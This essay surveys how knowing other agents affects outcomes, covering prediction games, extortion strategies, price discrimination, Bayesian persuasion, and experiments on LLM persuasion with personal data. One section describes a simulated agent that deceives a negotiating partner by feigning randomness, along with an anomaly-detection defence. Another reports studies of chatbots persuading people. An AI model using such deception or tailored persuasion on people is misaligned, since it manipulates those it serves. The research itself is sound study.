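Without prediction, Iran is better off developing weapons whatever Israel does, and Israel's best reply is to attack. Iran then gets 2 and Israel gets 3, although both would do better if neither acted, which would give Iran 3 and Israel 4. Now suppose Israel predicts Iran's choice with accuracy *p* and Iran knows it. If we again treat the ranks as payoffs, restraint gives Iran 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, and developing weapons gives it 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p*. Restraint is better for Iran once *p* exceeds three quarters. At 90% accuracy, Iran gets 2.8 and Israel 3.8, so both do better than without prediction.

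The threshold depends on how much Q gains or loses when P foresees her choice. Suppose cooperating gives her *a* if P foresees it and *b* if he doesn't, while refusing gives her *c* if he foresees it and *d* if he doesn't. If *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, she should cooperate when

*p* > (*d* − *b*) / [(*d* − *b*) + (*a* − *c*)]

For Iran this is 3/(3 + 1), or three quarters. The more Q stands to gain by going undetected, the better the predictor has to be.

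The Israel-Iran case differs from Chicken mainly in what the predictor wants to do when he foresees a hostile move. In Chicken, P gives way when he foresees that Q will go straight, so his foresight benefits her. Israel would attack if it foresaw that Iran would develop weapons, so its foresight would hurt Iran. Knowing that another player can predict them deters people only if they expect that player to respond in a way they dislike.

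Of the 57 games in which no outcome is best for both players, Brams and Kilgour found eight in which a good enough predictor can bring about a cooperative outcome that would otherwise be unstable. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not one of the eight, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. The predictor would defect whatever he foresaw, so the other player has no reason to care what he predicts.

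Brams and Kilgour also apply their model to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which many analysts have described as a game of Chicken. If it was, the United States' ability to predict the Soviet Union's choice should have hurt the United States, provided the Soviet Union knew about it. Brams and Kilgour think American preferences differed from those in Chicken. They quote Robert Kennedy's remark that "if they did not remove those bases, we would remove them", which suggests that the Kennedy administration would rather have attacked than let the missiles stay. If the United States had those preferences, and we again treat ranks as payoffs, the Soviet Union should withdraw once American predictions are better than chance.

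These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because Brams and Kilgour chose the rankings with the outcomes already known. The Soviet Union could see the American blockade before deciding, which the model does not allow for. Brams and Kilgour say economic sanctions seem to have been a major factor in Iran's decision, but they left sanctions out of their game. The 2015 agreement with Iran also did not last. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

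Being predictable can benefit Q more than predicting Q benefits P. Kovařík and colleagues imagine that Alice could let a company's AI system invest her savings of $100,000. If the system is honest, she and the company each make $25,000. If it cheats, the company takes her savings and the profit. Without a way to check, she refuses, and both make nothing. Suppose she can pay $7,000 to find out what the system will do. In one equilibrium, the company cheats 7% of the time, and Alice checks five times out of six and otherwise invests without checking. On average, she makes $16,250 and the company makes $25,000.

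Alice's trust can break down if she learns only how likely the system is to cheat. In their 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues use a version in which she makes $20,000 by trusting an honest robot and loses $100,000 by trusting a cheating one. If she paid to check and learned that the robot was honest 99% of the time, she would still trust it. Its owner can therefore lower its honesty to five times in six, where she only breaks even by trusting it. She then no longer gains enough to cover the cost of checking, so she stops checking, and without checks she cannot trust it. They also show that trust can survive if Alice can trust the robot partially, with less to gain and lose. The owner then has to keep it honest about 88% of the time to win her full trust.

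Prediction can also hurt both players. Kovařík and colleagues describe two business partners, one of whom keeps their share of the profits in a password-protected account. If the other could easily simulate the first choosing a password and then steal the money, the first would never agree to the partnership, and both would be worse off.

### Limits on prediction

P has kept each forecast to himself so far. If he announces his forecasts, Q can prove every one wrong by playing tails when he says heads and heads when he says tails. He could still write each forecast down, seal it in an envelope and be right every time.

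An online post, *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, applies this to a superintelligent AI that shows people a formal proof of what they will do. It argues that they still decide for themselves, because they can do something else and make the proof incorrect. Several readers replied that the AI wouldn't need to show them a true proof. If it knows how they respond to everything they might see or hear, it can show them whatever leads to the choice it wants.

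The readers' reply is stronger as an answer about power. Someone who always defies announced forecasts is easy to steer, because P can get heads by announcing tails. The father in Dahl's example could use his son's contrariness in much the same way. But as one of the readers said, such an AI can determine the outcome only as far as its control of the inputs allows.

Two players with conflicting interests also can't both out-predict each other. In matching pennies, exactly one player wins each round, so if P wins 60% of the time, Q wins 40%. They can't both be perfect predictors, because then P would always match Q's coin and Q would always avoid a match. If each tried to simulate the other in full, P's simulation of Q would have to include her simulation of him, which would include his simulation of her, and so on without end. At least one of them has to use an incomplete simulation.

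People can still predict each other when they want the same thing. Two friends who always meet at the same café can each be almost certain where the other will go, and both benefit.

### Extortion without a model of the other player

Like Petrov's gunman, a player in a game can have a lot of influence over another while knowing nothing particular about them. William Press and Freeman Dyson gave a striking example in 2012, in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*. In the usual version of that game, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose X and Y play for many rounds, and X remembers only what happened in the last one. X then cooperates with these probabilities:

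- 11/13 if both cooperated
- 1/2 if X cooperated and Y defected
- 7/26 if X defected and Y cooperated
- 0 if both defected

Whatever Y does, X's average payoff will be as far above 1 as three times Y's. To see why, count each round in which X cooperates as 1 and each round in which X defects as 0. After every round, take X's probability of cooperating next time and subtract the number for the round just played. Over a long game these differences must average out to zero, because otherwise X's rate of cooperation would keep rising or falling for ever. Press and Dyson chose the probabilities so that the difference is always

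[(X's payoff − 1) − 3(Y's payoff − 1)] / 26

For example, if both cooperated, the difference is 11/13 − 1, or −4/26, and the formula gives (2 − 6)/26, which is the same. Since the differences average zero, so does the formula, and therefore

X's average payoff − 1 = 3 × (Y's average payoff − 1)

Y can raise her own payoff only by raising X's three times as much. Her best response is to cooperate every time, which gives her about 1.91 a round and X about 3.73. If both always cooperated, they would get 3 each.

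X's power to extort comes from repeated control over part of Y's payoff, so X doesn't need to know what Y believes, how she decides or even whether she is a person. Y can still refuse to cooperate, which eventually leaves both with 1 a round. Press and Dyson point out that a player who simply adapts to get higher payoffs will give in. To do better, Y has to realise what X is doing and hold out for a fairer deal, so in this game knowing about the other player helps Y more than X.

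### Reasoning one level deeper

A player who holds out in this way is much like the receiver in an ultimatum game. The sender proposes how to split some money, and the receiver either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) simulated a repeated version of this game to see what happens when one player reasons more deeply than the other.

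The receiver assumes that the sender doesn't think about what the receiver is thinking. It considers only a few types of sender. One makes offers at random, and the others are selfish but will raise a low offer after a rejection. The receiver gains by rejecting a selfish sender's low offers early on, but it accepts anything from a random sender because rejections don't affect that sender's later offers.

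The more sophisticated sender can simulate all of this, and it pretends to be random. It opens with a generous offer that a selfish sender would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver concludes that the sender is random and keeps accepting. Over 12 rounds, the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects. The receiver can't detect the deception because it can't imagine a sender that has a model of it.

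Alon and colleagues then gave the receiver a defence, in a design they call the aleph-IPOMDP. The receiver still can't understand the deception, but it can notice that something is wrong. It makes two checks for each type of sender it knows about:

- Do the offers look like that type's? One way to test this is to compress the list of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program. A list that repeats itself too much compresses more than a random one would.
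- Are the receiver's total earnings within the range that type would produce?

If no type passes both checks, the receiver rejects every later offer, which leaves both players worse off. The sender knows how the checks work and still pretends to be random, but it has to make more varied and more generous offers to pass. In the paper's main example, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

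The threat works because the sender can predict the rejections and would otherwise have no reason to change its offers. As in Chicken, the player with less insight gains by making a commitment that the other player can anticipate.

The defence can also hurt the receiver. Strict settings make it mistake truly random senders for deceivers, which ends games it was profiting from. Against one of the deceptive senders, the receiver lost more than half its earnings under some settings. No setting was best against every sender, and a receiver in a real negotiation wouldn't know which kind it was facing.

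A better-informed agent can also help others. In a model by Harré and colleagues, two agents are stuck in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both defect and get nothing. They would get 1 each if both cooperated, but an agent that defects while the other cooperates gets 1.25, and the other loses 0.25. Half of the time, a third agent receives a signal that the pair's cooperation would produce something valuable. It also knows how the two make decisions and can change their payoffs. When the signal comes, it lowers the payoff for defecting alone to 0.75 and raises the payoff for cooperating alone to 0.25. Each of the two is now better off cooperating whatever the other does. The third agent takes 10% of what they earn, and they still do better than before.

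Harré and colleagues use the model to show how understanding others can improve what a group achieves. But the third agent gains its understanding of the pair and its influence over them at the same time, so the model doesn't let us separate the effects of the two. An agent that could change the payoffs without understanding the pair would have to find the right change by trial and error. The signal also matters, and it provides knowledge of the subject because it shows when cooperation is worthwhile, not what the two agents want.

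Harré and colleagues say that the third agent manipulates the others' payoffs. If the new payoffs are real and the other two agents know about them, this is closer to the doctor's offer to waive a fee than to manipulation that bypasses their judgement.

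## Economics: what knowing someone's preferences is worth

In pricing models, unlike in Harré and colleagues' model, we can vary an agent's knowledge of others separately from its means of influencing them, and calculate how much money each is worth.

### Three buyers and a seller

Suppose a company sells a download that costs nothing to supply, and three people each want one copy. A copy is worth $1 to Amy, $2 to Ben and $3 to Cara. The company knows these three values but not which buyer has which, so it sets one price for everybody. At $1, all three buy and the company earns $3. At $2, Ben and Cara buy and it earns $4. At $3, only Cara buys and it earns $3. The company therefore charges $2. Cara gains $1, because she would have paid $3, and Amy goes without.

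If the company knows what the download is worth to each buyer and can set separate prices, it charges Amy $1, Ben $2 and Cara $3. It takes all $6, and the buyers gain nothing.

Now add a second company that sells an identical download and knows just as much. If one quotes Cara $3, the other can quote her $2.99, and they go on undercutting each other until the price reaches zero. The buyers keep the whole $6. The companies' total takings in the four cases are:

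| | One seller | Two competing sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Can't tell the buyers apart | $4 | $0 |
| Know each buyer's value | $6 | $0 |

A company that is the only seller makes $4 even if it can't tell its customers apart. Knowing what each customer would pay adds $2, but it adds nothing if the company has competitors, if the law requires a single price, or if Amy can buy copies for the other two. Even a company that can recognise only Cara makes $5, because it can charge her $3 and get another $2 from Amy and Ben.

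A lone seller, unlike the driver in Chicken, can't lose by knowing more about its customers. Cara's best reply to a price is the same whatever the seller knows, so the seller can always ignore what it has learned and charge everyone $2.

This assumes that people accept any price up to what the good is worth to them, but real customers may refuse a price that seems unfair. If Cara would refuse to pay more than Ben does, knowing that the download is worth $3 to her earns the company nothing extra. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, note that firms often send personalized prices as private discounts, by email or through an app, to avoid a backlash.

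### What partial knowledge does

Sellers can rarely read each customer's mind, but they can often sort customers into groups and set a price for each group. Economists call this third-degree price discrimination. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out every way in which such sorting can divide the gains between a single seller and its buyers. Let *π*\* be the seller's profit at the best single price, and let *w*\* be what the good is worth to all the buyers together. Some way of sorting gives the buyers a gain of *u* and the seller a profit of *π* if and only if

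- *u* ≥ 0
- *π* ≥ *π*\*
- *u* + *π* ≤ *w*\*

No division can break these limits, because buyers never pay more than the good is worth to them, the seller can always ignore the groups and charge everyone the same price, and the two sides can't share more than the total gains from trade. Surprisingly, every division within the limits is possible.

Suppose there are 100 buyers like Amy, 100 like Ben and 100 like Cara. At the best single price, $2, the company makes $400 and the buyers gain $100. Now someone gives the company a list that puts all the Amys in one group with 50 Bens and 50 Caras. In that group, prices of $1 and $2 each bring in $200, so the company loses nothing by charging $1. The other group has the remaining 50 Bens and 50 Caras, and the best price there is $2, which brings in another $200. The company still makes $400, but everyone now gets a copy and the buyers gain $200.

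A different list could leave the buyers with no gain. It puts 50 Bens in a group of their own, where they pay $2 each. The company can take in $300 from the other 250 buyers by charging either $2 or $3. If it charges $3, only the Caras buy, and they gain nothing.

| What the company knows | Company makes | Buyers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $400 | $100 |
| Each buyer's value | $600 | $0 |
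| The first list | $400 | $200 |
| The second list | $400 | $0 |

(The company is indifferent between two prices in one group on each list, but moving a buyer or two between groups would settle the matter at little cost.)

The company earns nothing from either list, but one doubles what the buyers gain and the other eliminates it, so it matters a lot who draws up the lists. A platform that wanted to help its customers could tell sellers just enough about them to bring prices down. Bergemann and colleagues pointed out in a 2013 draft that customers would still have reason to be secretive. On the first list, half the Caras pay $1 and the other half pay $2, but a Cara who could pass for an Amy would be sure of paying $1.

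The theorem assumes that each buyer wants one unit, that every unit costs the same to make, and that whoever sorts buyers into groups knows what the good is worth to each of them and can group them in any way. If buyers want different quantities, the most extreme divisions are no longer possible, though sorting can still help or hurt both sides. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found a mistake in one of the paper's supporting propositions, but the theorem still holds.

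A regulator who sets rules for many markets won't know the mix of buyers in each one. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, therefore asks what could happen when only the range of values is known. With values of $1, $2 and $3, another mix of 300 buyers could gain up to $233 while the company still made $400. If values can lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, buyers facing a single seller can gain at most about 37% of that maximum on average, however anyone sorts them.

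### Competing sellers who know their customers

Real competitors seldom sell identical things. In a 1988 model by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives, which Rhodes and Zhou describe, two firms, say cafés, stand at opposite ends of a street, with customers spread evenly along it. A customer at one end would pay $1 more for a coffee from the near café than from the far one, and a customer in the middle has no preference. If coffee costs nothing to make and each café has to set one price for everyone, both charge $1.

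Suppose both cafés know where everyone lives and can quote each person a price. Someone a quarter of the way along the street prefers the nearer café by 50 cents. The farther one will offer her free coffee if it has to, so the nearer one can't charge her more than 50 cents. Nobody pays more than before, and the average price falls to 50 cents. The cafés earn half as much as they did when they didn't know where their customers lived.

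Rhodes and Zhou show that this depends on nearly everyone buying from some firm. When a uniform price would exclude many people, some of those who do buy value only one of the products at more than it costs to make, so the firm that makes it is in effect their only seller. In one of their numerical examples, personalized prices raise profits once a uniform price would exclude about 11% of consumers, and harm consumers as a whole once it would exclude about 18%.

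Consumers can be worst off when only some firms have the data. If most people would buy anyway, a firm with data can use low personalized prices to lure away customers who would have liked a rival's product better, and the firms together earn more. In such markets, making the firm share its data or stopping it from personalizing prices can help consumers.

Competition also protects only people who compare offers. *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers* (Tekdir, 2026) studies two firms with some customers who only ever consider one of them, such as households that have never switched energy supplier. If the firms can identify these customers, they charge them the monopoly price and compete for everyone else until the price falls to cost. So if Cara never looks at the second company's website, and the first company knows this, she may still pay $3.

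### Persuading a judge

An agent can influence someone's decision by setting a price, which changes what that person gets by saying yes, or by controlling what that person finds out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that controlling information can work even on someone who reasons perfectly and knows what the agent is trying to do.

In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know it. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, but by law he must report the full result.

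If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. He does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of every seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are not. An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

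| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 70% |
| Reveals the truth | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 100% |
| Best for the prosecutor | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 70% |

The prosecutor has raised the conviction rate from 0 to 60% without lying, and the judge is right as often as if she had heard nothing. She knows that he designed the investigation to get convictions, but she can't do better by ignoring its findings, because half of the people it incriminates are guilty.

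There is a simple formula for the highest conviction rate he can reach. If a share *g* of defendants is guilty and the judge convicts when the chance of guilt is at least *t*, then at least a share *t* of the people she convicts must be guilty. There are only *g* guilty people to go round, so the rate can't exceed

*g* / *t*

(or 100%, if *g* is larger than *t*). In the example, this is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

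The prosecutor's influence depends on his having to report what he finds. If he could say whatever he liked, he would call every defendant guilty and the judge would ignore him. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused. In their model, that duty helps a prosecutor who wants convictions, because it makes his evidence believable. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who can't commit to reporting what he finds never gains more than one who can. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) identifies conditions under which a sender who can't commit can gain just as much.

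### What it is worth to know the judge

To design the investigation, the prosecutor has to know the judge's threshold as well as how many defendants are guilty. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) points out that the standard model assumes he knows exactly what she wants, and that a real prosecutor might not.

Suppose her threshold is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8. If the prosecutor knows which it is, he can get 0.3/0.5 = 60% convictions from a lenient judge and 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% from a strict one, which averages 48.75%. If he doesn't know, he has to choose one investigation for both:

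- The weaker one incriminates 60% of defendants, but only a lenient judge convicts on it, so he gets 30% on average.
- The stronger one incriminates 37.5%, and either judge convicts on it, so he gets 37.5%.

He chooses the stronger one. Knowing the judge would therefore be worth 11.25 percentage points to him, much less than the 37.5 points he gains by controlling the investigation without knowing which judge he faces. Knowing the judge would be worth nothing to a prosecutor who had no say in the investigation.

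The lenient judge has more to lose from the prosecutor knowing her preferences. If he knows that she is lenient, he runs the weaker investigation and she is right 70% of the time. If he isn't sure, he runs the stronger one, which incriminates only 7.5 innocent people per 100 defendants, so she is right 92.5% of the time. She therefore benefits from passing for a strict judge. A strict judge has no such reason to hide her preferences, because she gets the same investigation either way.

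The prosecutor can also lose badly by overestimating how well he knows the judge's threshold. If he is sure it is 0.5 and it is really 0.51, his investigation falls just short and the judge convicts nobody. If he allows for the error and aims for 0.55, the judge still convicts 54.5% of defendants. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) examines more generally when a sender who knows the other person's preferences only roughly can do almost as well as one who knows them exactly.

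He might also learn about the judge by watching her. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) models a sender who deals with the same person many times and sees only her actions. She also has sources of information that the sender can't see, which makes her preferences harder to infer. In our example, a single case could be enough, because only a lenient judge would convict on the weaker investigation. A lenient judge who understood this might acquit a few people she would otherwise convict, to keep the prosecutor unsure about her.

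All of this assumes the judge draws the right conclusion from the evidence. Suppose she wrongly believes that 40% of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor knows both her mistake and the true figure. He can now incriminate two thirds of the innocent defendants, and she will still think an incriminating result means a 50% chance of guilt. She convicts about 77% of defendants and is right only 53% of the time, so she would do better to acquit everyone. But if she thinks only 20% are guilty, he has to offer better evidence. She then convicts 47.5% and is right 82.5% of the time, which is better than if she had known the true figure.

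*Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) reaches a similar result in a model of clients who misunderstand how two parts of a problem are connected. Their naivety can distort their sense of how often their interests agree with the persuader's, which helps the persuader if they overestimate it and helps the clients if they underestimate it. So a persuader doesn't always benefit from facing someone who reasons badly. But a persuader can't make a judge who reasons correctly worse off on average than if she had heard nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion regularly harms people, limited rationality may be the reason.

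### Why an informed trader may find nobody to trade with

The company and the prosecutor both gain from knowledge of the person. Knowledge of the subject matter can be harder to profit from, because others may work out what an agent knows from what it does. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) imagine a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. If the trader tries to profit by buying or selling before anyone else finds out, other traders can ask themselves why somebody suddenly wants to make this deal.

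Milgrom and Stokey illustrate this with a bet, which we can recast as a bet on the harvest. There are five possible crop reports, and the table gives the probability of each combination of report and harvest.

| Report | Good harvest | Poor harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Ruth can find out only whether the report's number is in the group 1–2, 3–4 or 5. Sam can find out only whether it is in the group 1–3 or 4–5. They consider a bet in which Sam pays Ruth a dollar if the harvest is good and she pays him a dollar if it is poor. The report is number 3.

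Ruth knows it is 3 or 4, which makes a good harvest twice as likely as a poor one. Sam knows it is 2 or 3, which makes a poor harvest twice as likely as a good one. If they think no further, they both accept.

They also accept the bet if they think one step further and consider what the other's agreement would mean. Whether the report is 3 or 4, what Sam knows would make him expect a poor harvest, so Ruth would learn nothing from his agreement. Sam reasons the same way about her.

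Ruth and Sam will refuse the bet only if they reason all the way through. If the report were 5, Ruth would know it and refuse. So if Sam knew that it was 4 or 5 and Ruth agreed to bet, he could conclude that it was 4, which favours her. He would therefore refuse whenever he knew that it was 4 or 5. Ruth can work this out, so if she knows that the report is 3 or 4 and Sam agrees to bet, she can conclude that it is 3 and the chances are even. She then has nothing to gain, and will refuse if she dislikes risk even slightly. Sam will refuse by the same reasoning.

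Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem generalises this. Suppose traders dislike risk, agree on how to interpret evidence, and have already made every deal worth making for other reasons. Then new private information can't lead them to trade, provided it is common knowledge that everyone involved finds the deal acceptable. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

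Real traders often fall short of this. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem in effect assumes every trader can calculate the equilibrium price, which removes the need to explain how prices form. People also sell shares because they need the money, which breaks the condition that they have already made every other worthwhile deal. And many reason no further than Ruth and Sam do at first. An informed trader can profit from all of these people. If nobody could, governments would have little need for laws against insider trading.

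### Why silence can give a seller away

Knowledge of the subject can also be worthless to someone who tries to profit by withholding it. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed sellers who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom found that buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000. The seller can choose whether to show buyers an inspection certificate that proves the car's value. If buyers assumed that a car without a certificate was average, they would pay $3,000 for it. Sellers with cars worth $4,000 or $5,000 would then show their certificates. The remaining cars are worth $2,000 on average, so sellers with $3,000 cars show their certificates too. The average falls to $1,500, so sellers with $2,000 cars do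 the same. Only sellers with $1,000 cars have nothing to gain from showing their certificates, and buyers pay $1,000 for any car without one. Economists call this unravelling. Every seller knows more than the buyers but still gets exactly what the car is worth.

Cara can't protect herself from the download company this way. If it quotes her $3, she may well guess that it knows what the download is worth to her, but the download is still worth $3 to her and she still can't buy it anywhere else. The car buyers are better off because they learn something about the car from the seller's behaviour.

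Unravelling requires buyers to know that the seller has evidence. Suppose only half of the sellers have a certificate, and buyers can't tell which half. In a typical group of ten sellers, five have no certificate, and their cars are worth $3,000 on average. The two sellers whose certificates show a value of $1,000 or $2,000 can stay silent and pass as sellers without one. Buyers then pay about $2,570, the average value of the seven silent sellers' cars. The seller of the worst car gets over $1,500 more than the car is worth, at the expense of honest sellers who have no certificate.

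Buyers also have to be suspicious enough when a certificate is missing. If they read nothing into its absence, they pay $3,000 for cars that are mostly worth less. The website Big Think reported on an experiment with an information-sharing game in which treating no news as good news reduced players' earnings.

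## Experiments: does knowing the person make persuasion stronger?

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor knew exactly how much evidence the judge needed to convict. Real persuaders usually know something vaguer, such as a listener's age or politics, and it is hard to tell how much this helps them. Experimenters can find out by giving facts about the listener to some persuaders but not others. Most recent experiments use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can give a model a fact in one conversation and leave it out of the next, whereas a salesman can't forget what he has noticed about a customer.

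### A few facts about the listener

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The models argued for a particular position in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

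The models got personal information in three ways:

- Some received the listener's first rating and a short explanation of it in the listener's own words.
- Some had trained on earlier conversations that came with this information and nine further facts about each person, such as age, gender, ideology and party.
- Some worked with a second model, which used all of this information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that listener.

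On average, the personal information added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, and no method added more than 1 point. Models told only to "Be as persuasive as you can" shifted opinion by about 8.3 points, so personal information made them roughly 5% more persuasive.

The researchers also compared instructions on how to persuade. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence made them 2.29 points more persuasive than the plain instruction did, about five times the gain from personal information. Two techniques that depend heavily on the listener did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences.

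Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found that messages tailored to the reader were not much more persuasive than a single generic message. Letting the reader discuss the issue with the AI was not much more persuasive than the generic message either. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

This disagreement matters because even a model that starts with no personal information soon learns what the listener thinks and why from what the listener says. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what some extra facts add to what the listener reveals anyway. Part of the advantage of conversation may come from this knowledge, but a conversation also lets the model say much more than 200 words.

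### Debates with GPT-4

Personal data seemed to matter more in an experiment with an older model. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They gave half of the opponents the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

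The table shows the change in the odds that someone would end up agreeing more with their opponent, compared with debates against a person who had no data.

| Opponent | Without personal data | With personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Human | (baseline) | −16% |
| GPT-4 | +22% | +81% |

Only the 81% increase is clearly too large to be chance. Human debaters did slightly worse with the data than without it, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

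Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive when it had data about the person it was debating, but their *Author Correction* (2026) attributed that result to a calculation error. The data raised GPT-4's odds of persuading the person by 49%, but the plausible values run from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. If the data made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. With only 150 debates of each kind, the study was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none.

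The researchers also ran the debates through software that counts features such as analytical wording and emotional tone. On these features, GPT-4's arguments looked much the same whether or not it had the data. The software could have missed a well-chosen example, but there is no obvious sign of how the data would have helped.

### When knowing the listener should help

Personal facts can help a persuader only if people respond differently to the same arguments and the facts show who responds to which. Suppose a campaigner has two arguments. Half of the voters move 10 points on hearing the first and 6 on hearing the second, and the other half do the reverse. A campaigner who can't tell the groups apart moves people by 8 points on average. One who guesses each voter's group with accuracy *q* moves them by

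10*q* + 6(1 − *q*) = 6 + 4*q*

At 60% accuracy this is 8.4 points, a gain of 0.4. The numbers are made up, but they show how knowing something about a person can still add very little to persuasion. Perfect knowledge would add only 2 points here, and nothing if the first argument worked better on everyone.

When accuracy falls below one half, the campaigner does worse than someone who knows nothing about the voters. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested messages based on wrong information about the reader. In two experiments, 658 and 642 people each read six social media posts asking for donations to charities, and could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 wrote some of the posts and people wrote the others. The writers either knew nothing about the reader or wrote for a particular age group, gender, political leaning and level of religiosity.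 Some of these tailored posts were shown to readers they didn't fit, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

In the first experiment, false personalization did harm and correct personalization did not help. In the second, correct personalization helped and false personalization did no harm. The human writers in the first experiment had academic training in behavioural science. Those in the second were lay people who wrote for their own demographic group and could earn more by raising more, so they may have understood their readers better, but they also had a stronger incentive. GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more money than the human ones in both experiments.

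False personalization harms a persuader much as a confident but wrong estimate of the judge's threshold harms a prosecutor. A persuader with unreliable data is safer using a generic appeal.

### Heart rates and pupils

A listener's body may reveal things that a questionnaire does not. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and argued aloud with a chatbot that opposed opinions they held. The headset measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations, and the chatbot received these measurements in two of them. The participants learned about this only halfway through.

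In the first two conversations, before they knew, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Their opinions also seemed to shift more when it had the measurements. Across all the conversations the researchers could score, people moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

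The experiment had only 24 participants, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. The measurements were associated with an extra shift in opinion of 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, but the plausible range is 0.06 to 1.07. Small experiments also tend to overestimate the effects they find, because a modest estimate would not have stood out from chance.

After people learned about the sensing, its advantage in the ratings fell to 0.33 points. The disclosure always came at the halfway point, after two conversations in a headset, so the drop may have happened because people knew about the sensing, or because they had become tired or used to the chatbot. The earlier advantage of 1.42 points doesn't have this problem, because it compares two conversations that both came before the disclosure, in an order that varied from person to person.

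A different problem does affect them. When the chatbot had the measurements, it was also instructed to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt to it. It had no such instructions without the measurements, so either the data or the instructions could have made the difference.

In a preliminary test, Wei and colleagues tried the data and the instructions separately. Judges detected adaptation to emotion almost every time when the model had both, 15% of the time when it had only the instructions, and 3% of the time when it had only the data. So the data did change what the chatbot wrote, at least when it had instructions to use them, but this test did not measure persuasion. In the main experiment, the adapting chatbot also asked fewer questions, with a question mark in about 68% of its replies, against 92% for the other version. People may have found it more persuasive because it was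 more assertive, whether or not it read their pupils correctly.

### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

Someone who uses the same assistant every day may tell it far more than six demographic facts. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot kept nothing between sessions, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about the person's personality, life events, hobbies and circumstances.

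How competent, useful and close people found the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalization. Personalization did affect how people took advice and how much they shared about themselves, and the effects differed between the chatbot that remembered and the one with a profile.

This trial bears on how an agent comes to know people, but it does not measure persuasion, because its chatbots were not trying to persuade anyone. If personalization leads people to confide more, an assistant that starts out knowing a little about someone could learn much more. Five days may be too short to see much of this, since people take months or years to build trust in a doctor or a friend.

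### Knowing the subject

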